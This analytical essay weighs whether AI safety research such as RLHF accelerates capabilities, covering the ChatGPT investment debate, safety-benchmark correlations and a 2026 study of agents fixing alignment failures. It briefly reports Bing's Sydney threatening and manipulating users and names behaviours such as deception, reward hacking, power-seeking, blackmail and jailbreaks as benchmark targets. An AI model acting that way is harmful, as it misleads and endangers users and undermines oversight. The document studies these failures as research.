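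An uneven distribution also makes B hard to estimate. Someone who studied 20 of those projects at random would have an 80% chance of missing the bad one and concluding that B was zero. Someone who began with the bad one because it was famous would overestimate B, which may be why people who have RLHF in mind give such high figures. Christiano's estimates suggest that the distribution is uneven. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent, while his model gives only 0.1% for all safety researchers together when A is 1%. His guess covers early language-model training as well as RLHF, so not all of that speedup was accidental.

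If a few projects do most of the harm, researchers should check projects one at a time instead of avoiding whole topics. This works only if they can recognise the bad ones beforehand. One commenter on Christiano's RLHF post recalled spending the two years before ChatGPT's success arguing, to people who didn't believe it, that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. So someone gave the warning, but researchers didn't agree on it in time for it to help.

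### Investment and hype

Christiano's model compares a spillover with what the same people would achieve in capabilities research. It omits that a safety technique can also speed up AI by attracting customers, whose money pays for chips and staff. His 30% correction makes this omission worse, because it assumes that safety research has no effect on the other 70% of what shortens timelines.

The effect could be large. Suppose B is 10% for the research part, but safety researchers also speed up the other part in proportion to their numbers, so that if they are 1% of the field they speed it up by 1%. The total acceleration is then 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 1%, or 0.73%. With C at 10, the ratio is about 7%, or about 73% if A is 10%. These are more than 20 times the corrected figures, although safety research still comes out ahead. Nobody in these discussions measured the effect on investment, so this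 proportional estimate could be far too high or too low.

The same commenter on the RLHF post estimated that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of that to RLHF. Christiano replied that people could make equally large claims for OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the effectiveness of the transformer design and the release of GPT-3. Together, these claims would add up to far more than 100% of the variation in AI investment.

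Christiano's reply works for a long list of separate causes, but when causes depend on each other, their effects can add up to more than the total. If ChatGPT needed both a large model and RLHF to succeed, removing either would have prevented all of the investment, so their effects would add up to 200%. RLHF's effect therefore depends on whether OpenAI could have succeeded with another training method, and how soon.

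### Whether the numbers still hold in 2026

By a 2025 estimate, about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on other safety work, such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The value of A depends on who counts as an AI researcher. The 600 technical researchers are 1% of a field of 60,000 and 10% of a field of 6,000, so Christiano's range still covers both a broad count of the whole field and a narrow count of people near the frontier. Hobbhahn and Räuker's estimate that about one paper in a hundred is on safety fits the lower end.

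The choice of count matters less than it seems if B changes with it. If 6,000 frontier researchers produce all the progress in a field of 60,000, each contributes ten times the field's average. A safety researcher whose spillovers equal 10% of that average therefore contributes only 1% as much as a frontier researcher. Counting only frontier researchers makes A ten times larger and B ten times smaller, so their product stays at 0.1%. Christiano's model gives a tenfold range partly because it changes A while holding B fixed.

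Headcounts also mean less once AI systems do part of the research. If agents triple the output of capabilities researchers but only double that of safety researchers, the effective value of A falls by a third. B may also rise, because work that makes agents follow instructions reliably over long tasks helps a company that uses them to build its next model. Amodei considered this kind of help the main cause of the 2026 speed-up.

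C has probably changed the most. Christiano thought it had been much lower than 10 in earlier years, when few people were making useful preparations, and expected it to rise as the wider world began to adapt. He also thinks losing a month close to the danger is worse than losing one while systems are weak. If only full-time safety staff counted as preparation, the 2025 estimate would make C about 2, since technical researchers are a little over half of those staff. Governments and the companies themselves now also do a good deal, so C should be higher. If C has reached 100, the ratio is between 10% and 100% even with B at 10%, or between 3% and 30% after the 30% correction. Someone who accepted Christiano's conclusion in 2023 could therefore reject it now without changing their view of how much safety research speeds up capabilities.

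In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares says he thinks many people can observe the behaviour of current systems at the same time, but that developing a new theory may take a generation of researchers who grow up with half-finished versions of it. Extra staff can't make up for lost years in that work. If AI can't be made safe without such a theory, an engineering project that brings dangerous systems forward takes time from the theorists and gives them nothing they need. Christiano disputes that safety progress depends on passing time while capabilities progress can be split among many people, and said Soares had presented no real evidence for this.

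### If the research does not make AI safer

Christiano suspects that many people who call safety research harmful really believe that it doesn't work. In that case, he argues, they should say so, because the research would be a waste even if it had no spillovers.

His numbers support this when the ratio is small. If a year of useful research by one team produces 100 units of benefit, then at a ratio of 1% its spillovers do 1 unit of harm. If the research turns out to be useless, the spillovers still do that harm, and the world also loses the 100 units the team could have produced on a better project. The loss from wasted effort is then a hundred times the loss from acceleration. At a ratio of 100%, the two losses are equal.

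A more common worry is that research delivers only part of the safety it seems to. If only a tenth of the apparent progress is real, the ratio of spillover harm to safety benefit is ten times higher, and Christiano's range of 1% to 10% becomes 10% to 100%. For the spillovers to outweigh the benefits, more than 90% of the apparent progress would have to be illusory at the top of his range, and more than 99% at the bottom.

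A discount of that size is not absurd for someone who shares Conjecture's doubts about current methods, or who expects companies to take more risks as systems become safer, as in Trammell's model. If companies take enough extra risk, safety progress makes catastrophe more likely even when A × B is zero. Christiano's model has no term for this effect.

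## How much RLHF and ChatGPT sped up AI

RLHF is the best-documented case of a possible capability spillover. Its developers published the method and their reasons for working on it, and OpenAI sold models that used it to different degrees. In early 2023, Christiano and one of his critics gave figures in a public argument about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of RLHF.

### How RLHF works

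A language model starts with pre-training, learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, says in Metacast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that a pre-trained model can generate text resembling random web pages. Such text is often unhelpful. In one published example, a user asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, and it produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one.

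*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses.

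Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which scores each response. If one response scores a and another scores b, the reward model's predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). This is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first is one point higher and 95% when it is three points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

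In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. This needs no further human work. For a response y to a prompt x, the model earns

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current model gives the response, π₀ is the probability that the supervised model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was after the first step loses about 2.3β points. The penalty keeps the model from drifting towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

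The second and third steps have an advantage over demonstrations, because people can often recognise a good response that they could not have written.

### From simulated robots to language models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one. With about an hour of human time, the researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, linked the work to worries that AI systems would pursue goals that don't match human values. They cited experiments on learning from human judgements going back to 2009, and described their own contribution as making the approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

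Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to produce the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to fail eventually, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action and because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to work on those problems, but before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to, and many in alignment, weren't interested in them because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He worked on RLHF partly to answer that objection.

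Applying the method to language models took several years. In mid-2017 Christiano tried it on an older type of language model, but the results weren't promising enough to pursue. From 2018 Irving led a larger team, which finished its first project on language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready to use in products. Ryan Lowe then led the group that did this. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, replaced him.

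The safety benefits came more slowly than Christiano had hoped. He expected more advanced techniques, such as debate, to start giving interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed a model about 100 times larger. He considers this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, because safety researchers could have studied something else until models were large enough, and by then other people would have built RLHF anyway.

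### What InstructGPT added to GPT-3

Raters compared responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers and preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also trained an InstructGPT model as large as GPT-3 and compared it with several alternatives.

| Alternative to the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
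|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after training on demonstrations only | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN, a set of public language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 after training on T0, another such set | 79% |

The margins of error are two to four percentage points. The third row is the most relevant to the dispute because it isolates what the reward model and reinforcement learning added to demonstrations. Raters preferred the full method nearly three times out of four. That shows a real difference in quality but not necessarily a large one, since people may consistently prefer a response that is only slightly better.

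The small model's win also doesn't mean it was more capable than GPT-3 overall. At first, RLHF made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pre-training into the last step of training. Customers mainly gained a model that did what they asked and made things up less often. On tasks that required using only the information provided, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

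The method also took little computing. The final training of the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. They worked on OpenAI's alignment team, so the best early evidence that RLHF made language models more valuable came from people using it for safety.

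### The 2023 estimates

Oliver Habryka, a critic who runs the forum LessWrong, valued ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect because he considered it the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also argued that RLHF was not bound to appear when it did, because 1.5 years had passed between the two releases and no other capabilities-focused company except Anthropic had built its own RLHF system.

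The interval was longer than that, about two and a half years, because OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in mid-2020 and ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Rivals therefore had more time to copy the method and didn't, which seems to support Habryka's argument. But Ouyang and colleagues published the full method for InstructGPT only in March 2022, so rivals had less than nine months to copy a demonstrated success. The longer interval also left more time for other improvements. Christiano replied that models had become significantly more capable between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the series on which OpenAI based ChatGPT.

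Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable, but less so once Habryka explained how broadly he was counting. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He guessed that investment could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that. Christiano was then probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised total investment by 2% to 5%. He also withdrew part of his objection that claims like Habryka's add up to more than the whole. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because independent effects partly cancel out.

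They still disagreed about how much time the money bought.

| What happened | Estimated acceleration | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| A 2–5% rise in AI investment for one year | Less than a week | Christiano |
| A 2–5% rise in total AI investment | 1–2 weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT, all effects included | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
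| The release of ChatGPT, all effects included | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |

The first row fits Christiano's guess of a few tenths of a percent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

A rough calculation also supports the third row. If AI spending doubles every year, a lasting 2% increase puts it a week and a half ahead of schedule, and a 5% increase puts it nearly four weeks ahead. Progress also depends on things that money can't quickly buy, so Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks is plausible. Habryka started from the same amount of money but thought it would go much more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, and so would count for three to five times as much. That alone turns one to two weeks into three to ten. He also thought there was some probability that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and he expected the new money to attract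 more.

Neither had data for these steps, and even the total was uncertain. Another participant pointed out that if four large companies each invested $50 billion, at $900,000 per new employee including equipment, each would have to hire about 55,000 people. He thought $50 billion for all of them together was more likely. The acceleration depends on the percentage by which ChatGPT raised investment, so the total matters less. If 2% to 5% is right and the total was $50 billion, ChatGPT added $1 billion to $2.5 billion, and the time gained is about the same as with a larger total. If ChatGPT did add $10 billion to a total of $50 billion, the increase was 20%.

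Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after analysts at the bank UBS calculated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. He also worried that Microsoft and Google, which he considered much less careful than the leading AI laboratories, were joining the race. He thought regulation would be harder to pass if both were committed to AI. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors.

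### Whether supervised training would have done as well

Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good sample dialogues without reinforcement learning. If so, RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT's effect, however large that effect was.

Two models that OpenAI sold to developers allow a rough comparison of supervised fine-tuning, used to train text-davinci-002, with reinforcement learning against a reward model, used to train text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested real but modest gains. A developer who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another user, who had tried to get interesting dialogue out of 002 with poor results, found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out.

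These are impressions from a few users, and the comparison has two flaws that bias it in opposite directions. OpenAI's supervised training for 002 used responses that human reviewers had rated highly, so comparing it with 003 shows what the reward model and reinforcement learning add but misses any benefit from the ratings. OpenAI also said that models trained in the same way might have used different data. Some of the improvement in 003 could therefore come from better data, in which case even the modest gain overstates what reinforcement learning contributed.

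Average quality may also be the wrong measure. One participant guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well they can prevent the bad ones. Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that developers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave much finer control over this. Christiano, however, thought the earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

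ChatGPT also differed from its predecessors in ways unrelated to reinforcement learning. OpenAI built it to talk directly to the public, while the earlier models were mainly for developers. It was free and easy to use, and it seemed to keep track of longer conversations. Christiano thought it went viral because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. text-davinci-003 came out only a few days before ChatGPT, so the public had almost no chance to react to the better model without the better interface. MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) reports that the success surprised even ChatGPT's makers. If they had known how valuable it was to combine a better model with a better interface, they would probably have prepared for it, and other companies might have built something similar sooner.

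### Bing's Sydney as a test

Habryka thought that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, released in February 2023, showed how a chatbot would do without RLHF. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft, in a hurry to respond to ChatGPT, had trained it with supervised fine-tuning alone. Sydney threatened users and tried to manipulate them. Habryka called it economically unviable and concluded that RLHF had made the difference in whether a company could sell its chatbot. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

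Gwern's guess was partly right. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate and bizarre responses. A Microsoft manager who described the safety work mentioned fine-tuning, simulated conversations and automatic classification of harmful ones, but not reinforcement learning.

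Other evidence complicates the explanation that Sydney behaved as it did because Microsoft hadn't used RLHF. A New Yorker article in late 2023, based largely on Microsoft sources, said that the company had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of responses. The article didn't make clear whether this was before or after the launch. Gwern thought Microsoft more likely did it after Sydney's behaviour had embarrassed the company publicly, which would also fit Habryka's prediction. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at the time and is now Shopify's chief technology officer, discussed Sydney in a 2026 Latent Space interview, *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*. The interview notes, as copied on MarketNews, describe Sydney's personality as "not an accident" and refer to what he learned from deliberately shaping an AI's character. If Microsoft chose some of the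 personality, missing RLHF can't explain all of it.

Even if Microsoft used no RLHF before the launch, Sydney is a poor test of what supervised training can do. Microsoft had rushed out an unfinished version of a new model. Sydney could also search the web during a conversation, so it read articles and posts about its own strange behaviour, and users planted text for it to find. One participant in the discussion thought that Microsoft had trained it much worse than supervised methods allow. Sydney often repeated itself. Text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, a Google chatbot from early 2022, did not, although both were trained without RLHF.

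Microsoft kept offering Sydney. According to Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, the company limited the length of conversations shortly after the launch, then slowly relaxed the limit as the model improved. The episode suggests that a chatbot with little or no RLHF could reach the market, with some damage to its maker's reputation.

### How soon rivals would have got there

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is strong evidence that the release changed what companies did. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, described large technology companies as losing sleep over generative AI less than two months after the launch. Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red", and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in early February 2023. Google could respond so quickly because it already had the technology in LaMDA, but ChatGPT made it more willing to release a chatbot and to spend heavily on the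 next one. A competitor could have had the same effect with a good enough chatbot trained without RLHF.

Even without ChatGPT, OpenAI itself would probably have provoked much of the reaction within months. It finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in mid-March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Christiano thought that if ChatGPT hadn't shown the public what language models could do, GPT-4 probably would have. Microsoft was also working on its chatbot before ChatGPT came out, and some users seem to have come across an early version in November 2022.

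Suppose ChatGPT only brought this reaction forward by 15 weeks. To speed up AI progress by one to four weeks, as Christiano estimated, the field would have had to move about 7% to 27% faster during that time. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would have required it to move roughly 50% to 100% faster, which is hard to believe because new staff need training and new data centres take far longer than 15 weeks to build. His estimate is plausible only if ChatGPT had effects that GPT-4 would not have had later, such as drawing in companies that would otherwise have stayed out. ChatGPT may have had such effects. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld technical details partly because of competition, though that rivalry might have developed by then anyway.

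The case that RLHF was inevitable is weaker than the case that chatbots were. Christiano thought Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, would have built RLHF or something as good. Habryka answered that Schulman was concerned about safety and would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said he would find RLHF teams more convincing as evidence that RLHF was inevitable if they had no connection to Christiano and his colleagues.

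Such teams are hard to find before ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind published a paper in September 2022 on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, but DeepMind staff had co-written the 2017 paper and Irving had since joined the company. The best evidence of independent interest is the earlier research, listed by Ouyang and colleagues, that used human feedback as a reward for training systems in dialogue, translation and story writing. These projects were smaller, but they show that the idea of training language systems on human judgements didn't depend on one group.

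Rivals' later use of RLHF doesn't settle the question either, because they adopted it after OpenAI had published the method and shown that the product sold. We can't tell from this whether they would have found it themselves. RLHF must have had some advantage over the alternatives for companies to adopt it so widely. An article that the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023) carried that September described it as driving AI development across the industry, and said that it had done more than any other advance to take chatbots into the mainstream. But companies have since changed the method. Anthropic, for instance, replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from AI systems, which suggests that a company starting without RLHF would have had more than one way to reach a similar result.

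### What the record can't settle

Christiano suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long. The same question applies to the early safety research on RLHF. Suppose that without this research an equally successful chatbot would have appeared later, and that the excitement over such a chatbot makes the field move 10% faster. Then the research brought later milestones forward by about nine days if the chatbot would have been delayed by three months, or about five weeks if it would have been delayed by a year.

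Nobody can observe that delay, because everyone who might have built the alternative soon saw ChatGPT and changed their plans. OpenAI could measure part of the answer by giving some users a version of the 2022 chatbot trained only with supervised learning and comparing how long each group kept using it. But the experiment would show only how much users valued RLHF. The investment came from executives and investors who were reacting to each other as well as to the product, and that reaction can't be rerun without RLHF.

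The 10% is just as uncertain. ChatGPT's release coincided with GPT-3.5's improvements, a free interface and the approach of GPT-4, so it's unclear how much each contributed to any later rise in spending. Habryka himself thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Christiano likewise thought the strongest argument against safety-minded researchers was that they had helped train large language models in the first place. He considered RLHF a lesser issue.

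## Whether today's safety research makes AI more capable

RLHF made GPT-3 far more useful with a small fraction of the computing power used to train it. Much current safety research involves different work, such as studying the insides of networks, training models to resist manipulation, writing tests for dangerous abilities and building AI agents that do alignment research themselves. The cleanest test of whether a technique increases capability is to compare the same model with and without it, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. The best-known attempt to measure the link between safety and capability compared different models instead.

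### Which safety benchmarks track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They first ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the results so that each test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results on which the models differed most. This sum, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

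They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer model. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one reverses the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the researchers called anything below 40% low.

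| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
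| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite users' tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better results on those benchmarks and describe the gain as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the two benchmarks most directly concerned with what people prefer, are both in this half, as the history of RLHF would suggest.

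Benchmarks with similar names could behave very differently. Older robustness tests, which use typos or trick sentences, had correlations of 46% to 82%, while the jailbreak tests had negative ones. Two measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also differed. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

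### Why the correlations don't measure spillovers

A high correlation shows that more capable models do better on a safety test, but not that safety research made them more capable. Suppose every company adopts a safety technique that raises its model's capabilities score by two points. The models stay in the same order, so the correlation is the same as it would be if the technique had no effect on capability.

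The correlations are better evidence that some safety research is wasted effort than that it makes AI more capable. If larger models will avoid common misconceptions anyway, a safety researcher who works on misconceptions adds little. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post, recommends leaving such problems to capabilities researchers and concentrating on those that greater scale doesn't solve. It adds that correlations can change. TruthfulQA scores seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and the post suggests sycophancy might follow the same pattern.

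A low correlation doesn't prove that research has no spillovers either. Better resistance to jailbreaks could still have the commercial effect that Christiano thought was missing from Hendrycks's definition of capabilities.

Later measurements complicate this picture. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states otherwise. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Research on honesty in this sense is therefore unlikely to amount to capabilities research, although research on "truthfulness" in general might.

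For agents, which carry out tasks with tools, the link between capability and safety depends on the test. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that computer-using agents that were better at following instructions generally behaved more safely, especially those from companies that don't release their models' weights. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) compared eight models on phone tasks and found that general capability had a correlation of 0.906 with one measure but only 0.239 with another.

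In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.60 with success on 40 retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. With about 40 models, the correlation was −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks, but the uncertainty was too wide to be confident that either had changed. Two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared among 18, so correlations from a handful of models are weak evidence in either direction.

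### Interpretability

The usual example of a spillover from interpretability is the induction head, a circuit that researchers found inside language models. When part of a text matches an earlier passage, the circuit finds that passage and predicts that the text will continue the same way. This helps explain how models pick up patterns from their prompts, so anyone designing a new kind of network has a reason to check that it can do the same.

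Poli and colleagues credited interpretability research for their 2023 work on longer inputs, and since they were the ones who benefited, this is reasonable evidence that the research helped. But it is almost no evidence that the help was large, because acknowledgements tend to be generous and we can't tell from theirs how much time the inspiration saved. The influence would also speed up the leading companies only if they built their main models on the new design.

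Developers can also use interpretability in training. In 2026, AI agents in an Anthropic study (discussed below) made models resist jailbreaks by combining ordinary training with edits to the "refusal direction", a pattern of activity inside a network that researchers had linked to refusing requests. The edited model followed instructions somewhat worse, so in this case an interpretability finding improved safety without an evident gain in capability.

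There is so much interpretability research that even a small average spillover into capabilities is worth knowing about. By one count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, 657 of 2,328 safety papers were about interpretability, more than any other topic.

Most of this work doesn't require powerful models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* examines the reverse question of whether safety research depends on more capable AI. It uses an AI model to judge how far 477 safety papers and posts relied on the strongest systems of their time. Only 13 needed such a system to reach their central result. In interpretability, 86.5% needed either no model or one well behind the frontier, as did all 43 theoretical papers. Stronger models helped in about a third of all cases, and the count excludes companies' unpublished work. Still, it weakens the argument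 that safety researchers must help build more dangerous systems to study them, which was what Conjecture's writers feared most.

### AI feedback and scalable oversight

RLHF needs people to compare responses, and large projects need many comparisons. Meta used more than 1.4 million for Llama 2-Chat. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons, often by checking responses against written principles, and developers train on its choices. This could make a system safer, because a company can state its principles openly and apply them to far more cases than people could review. It also reduces the cost of training for any quality that a model can judge, including good code, so companies that want more capable products have as much reason to adopt it as those that want safer ones.

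AI feedback and debate, Irving's proposal, are both part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't reliably check. Ren and colleagues are harsher about this area than about almost any other. They found that two datasets used in its experiments, QuALITY and GPQA, were simply capability tests. They also observed that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean giving feedback on each step of a model's reasoning and improving its mathematics. Their case rests on these measurements. They also describe a verbal argument against the area, that once human ratings are no longer good enough to train on, developers will need a better signal both to make models smarter and to keep them under control. But they list it among the intuitive arguments, for and against, that they consider dubious without data.

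Defenders of scalable oversight answer that nobody could supervise superhuman systems without it, for example to spot subtle malice in code that no person fully understands. The critics and defenders could both be right, in which case the research has both a large benefit and a large capabilities spillover. Companies would probably look for cheaper and better training signals even if nobody worried about safety, which limits how much time safety researchers can have saved them.

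One forum commenter guessed that companies avoid publishing this research because it is so useful for capabilities. Secrecy would keep any capability gains inside one company, but it would also keep rivals from getting the safety benefit.

### Tests that become targets

GPQA is a set of science questions built partly for safety research. Its creators hoped the questions would be hard enough for realistic oversight experiments, in which people must get reliable answers from systems that know more than they do. It has since become a standard test of how capable models are, and by 2026 Wang and colleagues were using it as one of two measures of general capability. No one has estimated how much GPQA sped up the arrival of better models, but the effect was probably small because there were many other hard exams to train against.

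Tests for dangerous abilities could become targets in the same way. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* distinguishes diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a system has reached some threshold, from those that researchers try to optimise. But a benchmark's creators can't control how others use it. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported results on one part of a bias test as a measure of safety, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. That misuse made a model look safer. Misusing a test of dangerous abilities could instead help make a model more capable, because reversing the test's score turns it into a measure of skill.

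That temptation is stronger for some skills than for others. Few companies would want to advertise a model's knowledge of biological weapons, but many would like a model that can carry out long software projects or find security flaws, and a well-designed test of either gives their engineers a target. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether engineers use tests this way, since companies seldom disclose everything they optimise during training. Companies can also write their own tests, and will do so more readily for profitable skills than for unprofitable ones. A public safety test would therefore save them some effort but is unlikely to lead them to work on a skill they would otherwise have missed.

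### The August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers

Early in 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. In April, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether models that already help to build their successors could give alignment researchers the same boost. The fullest test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August.

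They chose ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power-seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix it in a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and posted the result on a shared forum and leaderboard.

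The researchers measured progress on each failure with three to five benchmarks. If a model scored 40% before training and 85% afterwards, the method had closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score, (85 − 40)/(100 − 40). The overall result was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so agents couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected code that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used benchmark data. The researchers also held out another benchmark for each failure to test whether the improvement carried over.

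In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents found methods that worked on all ten failures. The methods also held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison on Petri, a tool that puts models through simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, against 20% for the human researchers. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea on each after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

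The comparison with humans makes the agents look better than they are. People had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as direct.

Another experiment came closer to ordinary development. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The best attempt used about 2,400 examples. The early version had already had some alignment training, so Sonnet 5's data doesn't account for the whole 65%.

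### Did the fixes make the models more capable?

Chen and colleagues gave the same models three capability tests before and after training, so their study is more direct evidence on spillovers than any correlation across models. Of the ten best methods, eight maintained or improved college-level knowledge, and seven maintained or improved school mathematics. All ten reduced instruction-following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

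The researchers allowed these drops because each was within its margin of error. But their check would catch only a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it can't support Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. If the methods had no effect on instruction-following and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times, so a modest loss is the more likely explanation.

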